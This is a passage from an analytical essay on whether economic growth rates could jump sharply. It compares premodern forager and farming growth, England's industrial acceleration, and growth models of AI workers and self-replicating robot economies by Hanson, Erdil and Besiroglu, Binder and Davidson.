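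Ben Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies in his 2020 review of premodern growth. Roodman called these studies his favorite part of the review because they suggest that farming set off separate accelerations in different regions. Since these came thousands of years apart, the transition could be abrupt in each region and still produce only a slow rise in the world total.

Long-run population growth is also a small difference between two large numbers, births and deaths. Zahid and colleagues estimate that growth of 0.04% a year required about 4.11 births per woman, given the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers. At 4.15 births, the growth rate would have doubled to 0.08%, roughly Hanson's farming rate. Cemetery studies suggest that farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. If death rates had not changed, the population would have grown by roughly 1.5% a year and doubled about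 every 46 years. Populations did not sustain growth that fast, so deaths must have risen almost as much as births.

### Growth between crashes

Recent hunter-gatherer populations have grown far faster than Hanson's average. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) uses records of births and deaths from ten small-scale societies. The hunter-gatherer populations among them grew by an average of 1.1% a year. At 1% a year, 100 people would become 7.5 billion in under two thousand years, so such growth cannot have been normal for long. Anthropologists call this conflict between recent and long-run growth the forager population paradox.

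Gurven and Davison calculated what would have kept populations from growing. If lower fertility alone did it, women in most of the societies would have had fewer than four children on average, which was true of only 7 of 75 comparable populations. If higher mortality alone did it, life expectancy at birth would have been about 22 years, well below that of any observed human population. If disasters alone did it, one that multiplied child deaths by five and adult deaths by twenty would have had to strike an average hunter-gatherer population every 21 years. A combination is more believable. If women had five children instead of about six and ordinary mortality was 20% higher, the same disaster every 120 years would be enough. Disasters that severe kill about as large a share of people as the epidemics that followed outside contact in the Amazon, which killed about 30% on average.

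Historical records also show growth interrupted by crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, used tax records from the 1550s onwards to study the Sámi, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering in northern Norway and Finland. Their population grew by 1 to 3% a year for decades at a time and then collapsed. One crash, between 1577 and 1590, coincided with a war between Sweden and Russia. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and the Sámi complained at the time of hunger and scarce game.

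Radiocarbon dates would miss such swings. Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this with a simulated forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, growing by up to 3% a year during the rises. They drew 5,000 artificial dates from it and built a curve in the usual way. The curve showed only a slow rise of 0.1% a year, close to the 0.07% a year at which the simulated environment became more productive. They conclude that archaeological growth rates for foragers reflect changes in how many people the land could feed, and are a poor guide to how fast people multiplied when they had the chance.

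A ratio as large as Hanson's can come from slightly less deadly disasters, even if growth in ordinary years stays the same. Suppose that a population of 10,000 foragers grows by 1% a year for about 70 years, reaches 20,000, and then suffers a disaster. If the disaster kills 49.99% of them, 10,002 survive, and repeating the cycle produces the long-run hunting rate of 0.0003% a year. If it kills 47.2%, about 10,560 survive, and the long-run rate matches that of farming, which is 250 times as high.

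The speed-up also depends heavily on which hunting rate one chooses. The table compares several with Hanson's farming rate of 0.077% a year.

| Hunting rate used | Growth per year | Speed-up with farming |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's average over two million years | 0.0003% | 250 |
| The same 400-fold rise over 200,000 years, roughly the age of our species | 0.003% | 26 |
| Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado, 11,000 to 4000 BC | 0.04% | 1.9 |
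| Recent hunter-gatherers | 1.1% | 0.07 |

None of these is clearly the right comparison. The rates for recent hunter-gatherers come mostly from populations in a good period, while the farming rate includes famines and plagues. The rate from Wyoming and Colorado may be partly due to the warmer climate after the last ice age, and it cannot have held for long before that. As Zahid and colleagues point out, projecting 0.04% a year back from the billion people alive in 1800 leaves only a handful around 50,000 years ago. Hanson's average describes how slowly the human population grew over two million years, if his starting population is right.

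Farming seems to have raised the limit on population, but there is little sign that it made people multiply faster than foragers could in good times. Foragers could not stay above the number that wild food would support, while farmers could clear more land and grow more on it. The population estimates that Gurven and Davison cite rise from about 4 million people 7,000 years ago to 425 million 500 years ago. That is growth of 0.072% a year, almost the same as Hanson's farming rate, although the prehistoric parts of such world estimates are usually based on assumptions.

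### Two and a half centuries of acceleration in England

Economists have better evidence about industry, especially for England, where it began. They still have to separate changes in productivity from changes in population. Most economists describe early England as a Malthusian economy. In such an economy, land is limited and population grows when wages rise, so better techniques eventually lead to more people instead of richer ones. Wages alone are therefore a poor guide to technical progress.

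Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, turned this into a way of measuring productivity. With a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages, and in its simplest form the relationship is

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how strongly extra workers depress wages. The Black Death of 1348 provides an estimate of α, because it cut the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70, so a 10% fall in population raised wages by roughly 7%. Any change in wages that population does not explain then counts as a change in productivity. By 1630, England had almost exactly the wages and population of 1300, which suggests that three centuries had brought no progress. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

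Bouscasse and colleagues' fuller model, which adds capital, puts productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They find that 1600 is the most likely starting date, but put only a 60% probability on a start before 1640. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 is uncertain by about 1% a decade either way. World population estimates for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of 0.4% a decade, which is well within that range.

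The estimated acceleration in productivity growth after 1810 depends on how the model treats land. If the model assumes land mattered as much in 1860 as in 1700, productivity growth jumps to 16% a decade. But coal-powered steam engines could do work that had previously needed animals and people, and so the land to feed them. When Bouscasse and colleagues let the importance of land change, it falls by about half between 1760 and 1860, and productivity growth is 5% a decade. They count the rest of the speed-up as a change in the structure of the economy, and total output rose just as fast under either assumption.

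Other economists work from output instead of wages. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted trends to annual output estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had built from farm accounts, probate inventories and trade records. Output per person grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% after that. Growth in total output, which also reflects population growth, peaked at 2.27% a year in 1857.

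The next table puts several estimates on the same annual basis. They measure somewhat different things, so comparisons are more meaningful within a row than between rows.

| Estimate | Earlier growth | Later growth | Points added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues | 0% (before 1600) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | 0.5 | infinite |
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues | 0.2% (1600–1800) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | 0.3 | 2.5 |
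| Output per person, Crafts and Mills | 0.03% (before 1663) | 1.03% (after 1822) | 1.0 | 34 |
| Output per person, Broadberry | 0.13% (1086–1700) | 0.48% (1700–1870) | 0.35 | 3.7 |

The last row comes from Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, which describes surprisingly little acceleration in income during the Industrial Revolution. Output per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the half-centuries after the Black Death and after the English Civil War. The population was falling in those earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each survivor. That kind of growth could not last. In the nineteenth century, income rose while the population was growing quickly.

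Broadberry attributes Britain's rise largely to its economy shrinking less often and less severely. Similarly, foragers' long-run growth was slow because of their crashes. In both cases, some of the apparent speedup in growth came from having fewer setbacks. But world output rarely falls now, so removing every recession would barely raise its average growth rate, let alone multiply it by a hundred.

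England's economic growth accelerated over about 250 years, from the first sustained productivity growth around 1600 to the peak in output growth in 1857. Productivity is estimated to have been growing at 40% of its later rate two hundred years before the final rise. Output per person grew at about a quarter of its later rate in the century before 1822, after a burst in the late 1600s that faded. The last and largest part of the acceleration took about four decades. Economic historians described a more sudden acceleration until the 1980s, when Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of early industrial growth downwards.

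People living through the early Industrial Revolution had little chance of noticing that growth was speeding up. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity rose, because the population was growing so fast. Bad harvests and wars also made output vary greatly from year to year. Crafts and Mills tried a method that lets the trend drift, and its margin of error was so wide that even Victorian growth was not significantly above zero by the usual statistical standard. They rejected that as an account of history and preferred a method with fixed breaks in the trend, but they could choose the breaks using centuries of later data.

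Hanson's factor of 60 applies to the world, and Britain alone never reached it. At its peak growth rate of 2.27% a year, British output doubled about every 30 years, roughly 30 times as fast as output in the farming era. The other half of the speed-up came later, as more countries industrialised and some caught up quickly. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, 38 times as fast as in the farming era, which is still below Hanson's 60.

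### What might have caused each transition

Climate helps explain why people in several regions began farming within a few thousand years of one another, after their ancestors had foraged for so long. About 12,000 years ago the world became warmer, its climate became steadier, and the air held more carbon dioxide, all of which favored crops. Population growth may also have pushed people into farming. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* uses radiocarbon dates to look for population growth around the sites with the region's earliest domesticated plants, and treats that growth as a cause of farming. If that is right, farming was partly a result of the growth that Hanson attributes to it.

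Ecologists add that a population stops growing when it runs out of the scarcest thing it needs. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* states that foragers have a high natural growth rate, so the question is what limited their growth. Farming eased one limit, the supply of wild food.

For industry, economists have many more explanations, and a start date of 1600 counts against some of them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast credited the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which divided power between king, parliament and courts and made property more secure. But Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, so more secure property did not start the growth, though it may have helped it continue. In their simpler model, growth barely changed after the revolution, rising from 4.2% to 4.5% a decade.

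Several earlier developments fit the date better. Henry VIII had seized and sold the land of the monasteries, and skilled refugees were arriving from the Continent. Printing had made books cheap and raised literacy. Overseas trade was expanding, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Robert Allen has argued that small farmers had gained firmer rights to their land and so had more reason to improve it. Karl Marx thought almost the opposite, that landowners drove peasants off the land and created a class of wage laborers for capitalists to employ. Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey emphasise culture, especially the belief that science and reason could improve human life. These accounts are hard to test against one another because many of the changes overlapped.

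Allen has a more specific explanation for the inventions of the eighteenth century. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal and saved labor paid for itself in Britain when it would have lost money elsewhere. This accounts for the spinning jenny and the steam engine, and for Britain's lead over other countries. His explanation presupposes the growth of the seventeenth century, which had raised wages. Broadberry combines the two approaches, arguing that inventors responded to high wages and cheap fuel in a society shaped by the Enlightenment.

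Oded Galor and others developed unified growth theory to explain the slow centuries and the fast ones with a single model. It starts from Kremer's loop between population and ideas and adds schooling. As techniques change faster, education becomes more valuable, and parents eventually have fewer children and educate them better. Population growth then stops absorbing the gains, so income per person can keep rising. The theory predicts slight growth in income late in the Malthusian era, and Crafts and Mills note that Britain's modest growth before the Industrial Revolution fits this prediction. Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed a simpler mechanism. In their model, the economy can use an old technology that needs land and a new one that does not. The new technology improves even while no one uses it, and the economy switches to it once it becomes profitable.

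In 1600, an observer could have listed printing, foreign trade and changes in land ownership as possible causes of faster growth, but would have had little reason to expect any of them to end centuries of stagnation. Printing had spread across Europe, but not every country that had it became an industrial leader. By the 1780s, a careful observer could have seen that coal and machines were replacing land and muscle. Yet the best-known economic thinking of the time still predicted that population growth would keep wages near subsistence. Malthus published that argument in 1798, about a decade before British productivity growth sped up for the second time.

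The size of the jump in growth would have been harder to predict than its direction. Explanations based on printing, property or culture do not imply any particular growth rate. Formal models can produce one, but economists built them already knowing what had happened. The explanation based on coal and land comes closest to implying a number, because the declining importance of land accounts for about 11 of the 16 points of productivity growth per decade that a simpler model finds after 1800. But that estimate also comes from fitting data on rents and capital after the event.

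### Adding points or multiplying rates

The British evidence gives good support to Benjamin Jones's objection that historical ratios depend on a tiny and uncertain starting rate. In the table above, the increase in the growth rate ranges from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, while the ratio of later to earlier growth ranges from 2.5 to infinity. Crafts and Mills put the early growth of output per person at between 0.00% and 0.06% a year. Growth later sped up 17-fold if the upper figure is right, and the ratio is infinite if the lower one is, but in both cases growth rose by about one percentage point.

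Jones supports the difference with an argument from the economist Lant Pritchett that requires no ancient data. People cannot survive below a certain income, and American income per person is now about 100 times that threshold. If it had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been at the threshold about 230 years ago. Americans and their ancestors were alive well before then, so income must have grown much more slowly for most of history. This sets a firm upper limit on early growth but no lower limit, and estimating the ratio of modern to early growth requires both. Jones adds that whether growth sped up smoothly or in a step does not matter here.

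The two methods lead to very different forecasts from the same history. Adding another three points to today's 3% doubles the growth rate to 6% a year, and the world economy would double in about 12 years. Multiplying 3% by 60 gives 180%. If that is a continuous rate, output grows sixfold in a year and doubles every 20 weeks. If it is a simple annual percentage, output ends the year at 2.8 times its starting level and doubles every eight months. Multiplying by farming's 250, which is more than a hundredfold jump, gives a continuous rate of 750%, and output doubles every five weeks.

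Even the three-percentage-point increase in growth was gradual. Britain's trend growth in total output took two and a half centuries to rise to a little over 2% a year, and the world did not reach 3% until the twentieth century. Someone who uses the difference in growth rates to predict future growth should expect the next three-point increase to be slow too, unless there is a particular reason for it to be faster.

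The best defence of comparing growth rates by ratio is that comparing them by difference would have failed badly before. Davidson made this point with an imaginary economist of 1600 and round numbers, and Hanson's figures allow a fuller test. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 knew that farming had raised growth from 0.0003% to 0.077% a year and expected one more transition of the same size. Adding the same number of points gives 0.15% a year, while multiplying by the same factor of 250 gives 19%. The actual result was between 3% and 4.7%, depending on whether one uses recent world growth or Hanson's 15-year doubling time. The additive forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 20 to 30, and the multiplicative one is too high by a factor of 4 to 7. The multiplicative forecast is closer, and a forecaster using it would at least have expected a transformation.

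But this success depends on the figure of 250. If farming only raised long-run growth from the 0.04% of the Wyoming and Colorado foragers to 0.077%, the ratio is 1.9, and multiplying 0.077% by 1.9 gives 0.15% again. Ratios would then have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution, just as differences did. Davidson's suggestion of counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings does not settle which pre-farming rate to use, because both qualify. Hanson's hunters doubled about nine times over two million years, and the Wyoming and Colorado foragers doubled about four times over seven thousand, which makes the foragers' growth rate 130 times the hunters'.

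The only large increase that is well supported is the one for industry, when the growth rate of the world as a whole rose about 40- to 60-fold. For farming, the evidence allows anything from about 2-fold to 250-fold. This is enough to rebut the claim that growth can never rise by more than a few points. It also lends some support to the five- to tenfold rise that most modern writing discusses, since the world has already seen a larger one, spread over centuries. The evidence for a hundredfold jump is thin, because only the transition to farming might have exceeded that, and its size is too uncertain to tell.

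A theoretical argument also supports using ratios, and it does not depend on data about ancient populations. Suppose that growth is limited by how fast an economy can produce more of its scarcest input. For foragers that input was wild food, and for farmers it was land. Hanson suggests that for the modern economy it is human labor. If factories could build workers in months, rather than the roughly twenty years it now takes to raise one, growth might speed up in proportion to the time saved. The new growth rate would then depend on how quickly machines can make more machines, regardless of what happened in 4000 BC or AD 1800.

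## Growth theory: machines that replace workers and build more machines

Robin Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) models growth as a market for capital and derives how a new technology would have to change that market to cause a jump in growth. The conditions are strict, and Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet them quickly. Machines that can do human work are the best candidate, because they would remove the main limit on how much an economy can usefully invest. But most estimates of how fast such machines could multiply give a doubling time of about a year, which would make growth 20 to 30 times faster than today's, well short of a hundredfold jump.

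### What very fast growth demands of investment

Capital here means anything that helps to make products, including machines, buildings, software and people's skills. An economy can use its capital to make things for people to consume, or to make more capital. Hanson's model describes the choice with three equations:

r = p + a × g

r = i × A

g + n = s × A

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
|---|---|---|
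| g | Growth of consumption per person | 2% a year |
| n | Population growth | 1.4% a year |
| p | Rate at which people discount the future | 3% a year |
| a | Risk aversion: how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer | 1 |
| r | Market return on capital | 5% a year |
| i | Share of an investment's return that the investor keeps | 50% (assumed) |
| A | Total return on capital used to make more capital, after wear and tear | 10% a year |
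| s | Share of capital used to make more capital | 34% |

The first equation gives the return that investors demand. People want a reward for waiting, and they want a larger one if they expect to be richer later, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. After a hundredfold jump, people might expect to consume 19 times as much next year. If *a* equals 1, an extra dollar next year would matter a nineteenth as much as one today, so nobody would invest a dollar without expecting to get back more than $19.

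The second equation allows for benefits that investors cannot capture, such as an invention that competitors copy. The third is simple accounting. In 1995, for example, about a third of the world's capital was making more capital at 10% a year, so the economy grew 3.4%.

Combining the three gives

g + n = s × (p − a × n) / (i − a × s)

(The version printed in the paper has only g on the left and does not reproduce the paper's own figures for 1995.) The term p − a × n is only a percent or two, so growth can be very fast only if the bottom of the fraction is close to zero. That requires s to be close to i/a. Since s cannot exceed 1, i must also be smaller than a. With a equal to 1, investors therefore keep less than the full return, so their projects benefit other people on balance. Finally, A must be far larger than p when the economy is investing that much.

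In the model, investors' own choices bring s close to i/a, so meeting that requirement does not depend on coincidence. If the total return A rises from 10% to 20% and all else stays at its 1995 value, s rises from 34% to 42%. If A rises to 600%, s reaches 49.7%, and it can never pass 50%. Extra saving can therefore speed growth up by a factor of about 1.5 at most, and any further speedup must come from a higher return.

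A total growth rate of 300% a year, continuously compounded, is almost exactly a hundred times today's rate. If half of all capital is used to make more capital, the return must be 600% a year, so capital has to pay for itself in two months, compared with ten years in 1995. Even if the economy reinvested all its output, capital would need to pay for itself in four months.

### The worst project that anyone funds

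The return A in these equations is the expected return on the worst project that still attracts money. Investors fund the best projects first and work down the list until the next one no longer pays enough. Hanson argues that competition uses up most of the extra return on the projects at the top of the list, so a few spectacular ones would not raise growth by themselves.

Few people own the long-term right to carry out a particular project. Suppose a new kind of software would return 600% if a company waited five years for better computers, but would roughly match the market return if it started now. A company that waits will lose the market to a rival, so everyone starts as soon as the project is barely worthwhile. Hanson's example is Microsoft, whose dominance of personal computer operating systems gave it many very attractive investments. Several companies had competed for that position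 earlier, and they spent more because it was so valuable.

A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may therefore leave the growth rate unchanged. To raise the return on the worst project that gets funded, it must improve almost every kind of capital. Computers in 1998 fell far short of this. Hardware was getting cheaper very quickly, but training people who understood both computers and the business that used them was not.

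Hanson thought many technologies together might slowly achieve what one could not. He calculated the ratio s/i at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and projected that it would approach 100%, where growth becomes extremely fast, around 2150. This is weak evidence because he inferred the ratio from growth rates instead of measuring saving, so he was indirectly projecting growth itself. The trend also has not continued. With total growth of 3% and growth per person still at about 2%, the same formula now gives 60%.

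### Labor as the input that investment cannot buy

In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggested that machines that could replace workers might be a broad enough technology. Most income in rich countries is wages, so such machines would affect nearly every project on the investors' list. He ruled out even radical nanotechnology because it would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which makes up less than 10% of the American economy.

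Replacing workers also changes how returns behave as the economy invests more. Economists often approximate output as

Y = T × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where T is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital. If capital doubles while labor stays the same, output rises by only 23%, and each unit of capital produces 38% less than before. After three doublings of capital, output has not even doubled, and each unit produces less than a quarter of what it did at the start. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment. This is why saving more cannot speed up growth for long in an ordinary economy.

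If machines can also supply labor, investors can double labor and capital together. Output then doubles too, so each unit of capital remains as productive as before. Growth settles at the share of output reinvested, multiplied by output per unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. Economists call an input accumulable if investing output produces more of it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which capital effectively reproduces itself, and find that this would speed up growth dramatically even without automating research.

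Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that the shortage of workers also explains why people now invest so little. He notes that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of what they invest replaces old capital. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them. Robot workers would make those factories worth building, so an automated economy could reinvest a much larger share of its output.

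### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers into a standard growth model. At first, computers are too expensive to replace people and only make them more productive, so wages rise. Once a computer that can do a person's job costs no more than the person, companies build as many as they can use. Writing his result with simpler symbols, the growth rate is

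(T′ + h × H′ + c × P′) / (1 − k − c)

T′ is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), H′ is population growth (1.5%) and P′ is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%, which halves their price every two years). The weights h, c and k measure how strongly output depends on human labor, computers and other capital. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5.

With these figures, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When computers take over human jobs, labor's weight shifts to them, so h falls to zero and c rises to 0.27. Output then grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

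Growth rises tenfold because the formula's numerator becomes five times as large, since cheaper computers now mean cheaper workers, and its denominator halves, since output can be reinvested in workers. Halving the denominator doubles growth, which matches Hanson's later estimate, in the Spectrum article, that making workers to order could double or quadruple growth. If people still insist on human beings for some services, so that h falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

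Hanson chose these numbers to be conservative. If he raises all three weights by a fifth and slows general technological progress so that growth before the change stays the same, the new doubling time falls below six months, about 35 times the old growth rate. The denominator shrinks from 0.23 to less than 0.08, so small further changes would have enormous effects. The model also assumes that companies can build machine workers instantly and that the machines never wear out. These assumptions matter little if the economy doubles every 18 months, but a great deal if it doubles every few weeks.

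A variation of the model, in which technology improves with use, is even more sensitive to the weight of human labor because faster growth brings faster technological progress. When the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months, compared with 14 years in the basic model. If the weight falls to 0.24, growth no longer has a steady rate and accelerates without limit. The weights that produce a hundredfold jump, or any faster steady growth, all lie between 0.241 and 0.240. The model can show that such growth is consistent with ordinary economic assumptions, but nobody could measure labor's weight accurately enough to use it for a forecast.

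Hanson cited his own statistical projection to show that 45% growth was not too strange to consider. Its median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, though he noted that the uncertainty was large. World growth is still about 3% a year.

### Why brain emulations might bring a sudden change

Companies have been automating jobs gradually for two centuries, but in the Spectrum article Hanson explains why machine workers might raise growth abruptly. He pictures human tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. So far the water has covered one low area at a time. If many of the remaining tasks lie on a wide plateau just above the waterline, a small further rise will flood them all.

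He expects such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines are whole brain emulations, computer models that copy a particular person's brain cell by cell. An emulation would be about as good as its original at most mental tasks, so emulations would become cheaper than people in most jobs at about the same time. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, and the millionth only thousands.

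His three reasons why growth would then speed up correspond to parts of his model. Quicker production of workers is the feedback in the bottom of the fraction, cheaper computing raises the top, and computers that improve with heavier use appear in the variation with learning. None of these requires machines to be more intelligent than people. Hanson later named the process in the title of a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

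### Three drivers of a tenfold rise

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the most systematic modern version of this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They identify three separate ways AI workers could push growth to 30% a year.

One is increasing returns. If both workers and machines are accumulable, doubling them doubles output, and some of the extra output pays for research that makes everything more productive. Output then more than doubles, and growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this happens even if doubling all physical inputs raises output by only about 60%, provided that research pays off as well as it has in the United States. (The next section covers research feedback.)

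The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly, which would raise growth even if technology stood still. In their model, everything depends on what it costs to build an AI system that does one person's work. For growth to exceed 30% a year, the cost must be below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is now the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That is also roughly their estimate of the actual cost, based on a common guess that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at current hardware prices, though those prices have been halving about every two and a half years.

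A hundredfold jump requires much cheaper AI workers under the same formula. Growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate and to the cost per worker raised to the power −0.7, so a tenfold increase in growth requires AI workers to be about 26 times cheaper. For a hundredfold jump, an AI worker would have to cost about $570 with a saving rate of 20%, or about $2,100 with a saving rate of 50%. At the recent pace, hardware would become 26 times cheaper in about 12 years. But the formula assumes that very cheap workers can make up for a shortage of machines and buildings without limit, which is much harder to believe at $570 than at $15,000. It also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

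The remaining driver is a one-off gain from automating many tasks quickly. Suppose that machines take over 90% of tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them, while people move to the remaining 10%. Each remaining task then has ten times as many workers, which raises output tenfold. If tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises another tenfold because the automated tasks no longer limit it. The total increase is 100-fold.

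The growth rate depends on how long this takes. A 100-fold gain spread over ten years is 58% growth a year, which easily counts as explosive. For the growth rate to rise a hundredfold, the whole gain would have to come within about 19 months, and growth would then fall back. Even the ten-year gain needs far more computers than exist. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labor force.

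They claim only a tenfold rise partly because that is how they define explosive growth, and partly because their evidence fits that scale. In their model with AI workers, growth just reaches 30% with a familiar saving rate and their central estimate of costs. They do not try to calculate how fast growth could get before something else ran short, though increasing returns could in principle raise it to any rate. After weighing nine counterarguments, including regulation and scarce energy, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their three drivers are all reasons for growth to speed up, but none is specific to a tenfold rise. The size of the increase depends on costs, saving and the speed of automation.

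### How quickly an industrial economy could copy itself

In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder distinguishes between kinds of machines rather than treating them all as one kind of capital. He uses American input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, including how much steel goes into machinery and how much machinery goes into steel mills. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into expansion. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

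In an economy growing at this rate, construction would rise from about 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Few consumer goods or services would remain. The next table compares several of Binder's cases with a hundredfold jump.

| Case | Continuous growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple of today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's production methods, robots and computers at expected cost, plants running around the clock with normal stops | 0.79 | 10 to 11 months | 27 |
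| The same, with costlier mining and energy and time to build | 0.59 | 14 months | 20 |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 11 |
| Today's methods, free labor, no stops of any kind | 1.38 | 6 months | 47 |
| Existing or historical methods, chosen for speed | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months | 34 to 68 |
| A hundredfold jump | 3.0 | 12 weeks | 100 |

With present methods, even free labor does not produce a hundredfold jump in the growth rate. Once robots replace workers, growth is limited by how long factories, power stations and machine tools take to produce more of themselves. Binder's model differs mainly on this point from Erdil and Besiroglu's model with AI workers, in which ever cheaper workers raise growth indefinitely. Binder's is more convincing at these growth rates because it tracks the equipment each industry uses, although it also holds technology fixed.

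The case with consumption uses the same rule as Hanson's first equation. People who expect to be much richer soon want to consume some of that wealth now. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would want so many goods, since one person can only use so many cars. Others replied that states in an arms race could absorb any amount of output. Binder likewise expects competition between companies and countries to keep investment high. He calculates that output would double every 20 months if they reinvested half of it.

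His estimates also measure physical output, such as tons of steel and numbers of machines, rather than gross world product. He does not try to convert one into the other because prices would change so much. An economy that doubled its stock of excavators every year but offered few new services might record much slower growth in official statistics.

An economy would also take time to reach these speeds, because today's economy has too few of the machines that make other machines. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two years to double again.

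### Robots that pay for themselves in six weeks

Some individual investments would already pass Hanson's two-month test. Binder supposes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. The robot would produce about $260,000 of value a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He estimates that a computer server that replaces office workers could pay for itself in one week.

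These are returns on the best projects. They depend on human wages, and as companies install millions of robots, the value of each additional robot falls. Investors then put their money into whatever is scarce next, such as steel mills or power plants, where the return is lower. The economy's growth rate depends on the return investors can still earn after all the best projects have been taken.

Binder finds the same pattern in physical terms. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long each industry takes to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital, including everything its suppliers use. Computing takes about 10 days, machine tools 29 days, and oil and gas extraction 41 days. But on the same assumptions, the whole economy can double no faster than about every seven months, a growth rate of 1.15 a year. A machine tool industry can replace its own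 machine tools in a month, but it also needs buildings, steel and electricity, and other industries need machine tools too.

Older technology can help a robot economy grow faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Companies spent those decades replacing expensive workers with machinery, so each unit of output now needs more capital. If robots made labor cheap, a 1947 steel mill with many workers and little equipment could be the better choice. Combining the fastest methods from several decades with cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and factories without offices brings the rate to 1.84, or 62 times today's.

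Construction time also matters much more for a hundredfold jump than for a tenfold one. Capital tied up for a year in an unfinished factory misses a year of growth. In a simple model, an economy growing 30% a year can make up for this delay with capital that is 30% more productive, but an economy growing 19-fold a year would need capital 19 times as productive.

### The reproduction time that a hundredfold jump needs

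For a hundredfold jump, the economy's whole stock of capital, including its machine workers, must double every 12 weeks. If new equipment comes into use continuously, an economy that reinvests everything must produce the equivalent of its whole capital stock every four months. Its capital doubles sooner than that because new machines start making more machines before the four months are over. An economy that reinvests half its output must produce the equivalent of its capital stock every two months. If copies are useful only when complete, each generation must take no more than 12 weeks with full reinvestment, or about seven weeks if half the copies go to other uses.

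No existing industrial system reproduces itself that fast, and the case that one could depends on better technology. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Binder lists their work among estimates that full automation would let the economy double in about a year. From there, robot growth would speed up continuously, reaching a 12-week doubling time in one to five and a half years, after the number of robots had multiplied between 4-fold and 1,400-fold. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings, about 1,200 times today's growth rate. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that copy themselves, and finally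 builds products atom by atom.

One reader of the Forethought report objected that solar panels would slow a self-copying factory's growth, because they take time to produce the energy used to make them. Present silicon panels take about a year. A reply pointed out that duckweed, a floating plant that also runs on sunlight, doubles in a day or two.

Binder has since worked out a faster power system in detail. It uses thin plastic solar panels, rolled out on the ground and built to last a year instead of 25. Including the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, the system could double in roughly 9 to 23 days. Some of its parts, including the two-layer solar cells, do not yet exist at commercial scale. The calculation covers only energy. With current technology, free energy would raise the whole economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5, around 50 times today's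 rate. Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with the new power system, but is less sure about robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains.

Smaller machines could also shorten the doubling time. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a machine shop that copies itself could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of the normal size, because many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. The small shop would copy itself many times before building full-sized equipment. Doubling every five weeks would be fast enough for a hundredfold jump, but the estimate is rough and nobody has built such a shop.

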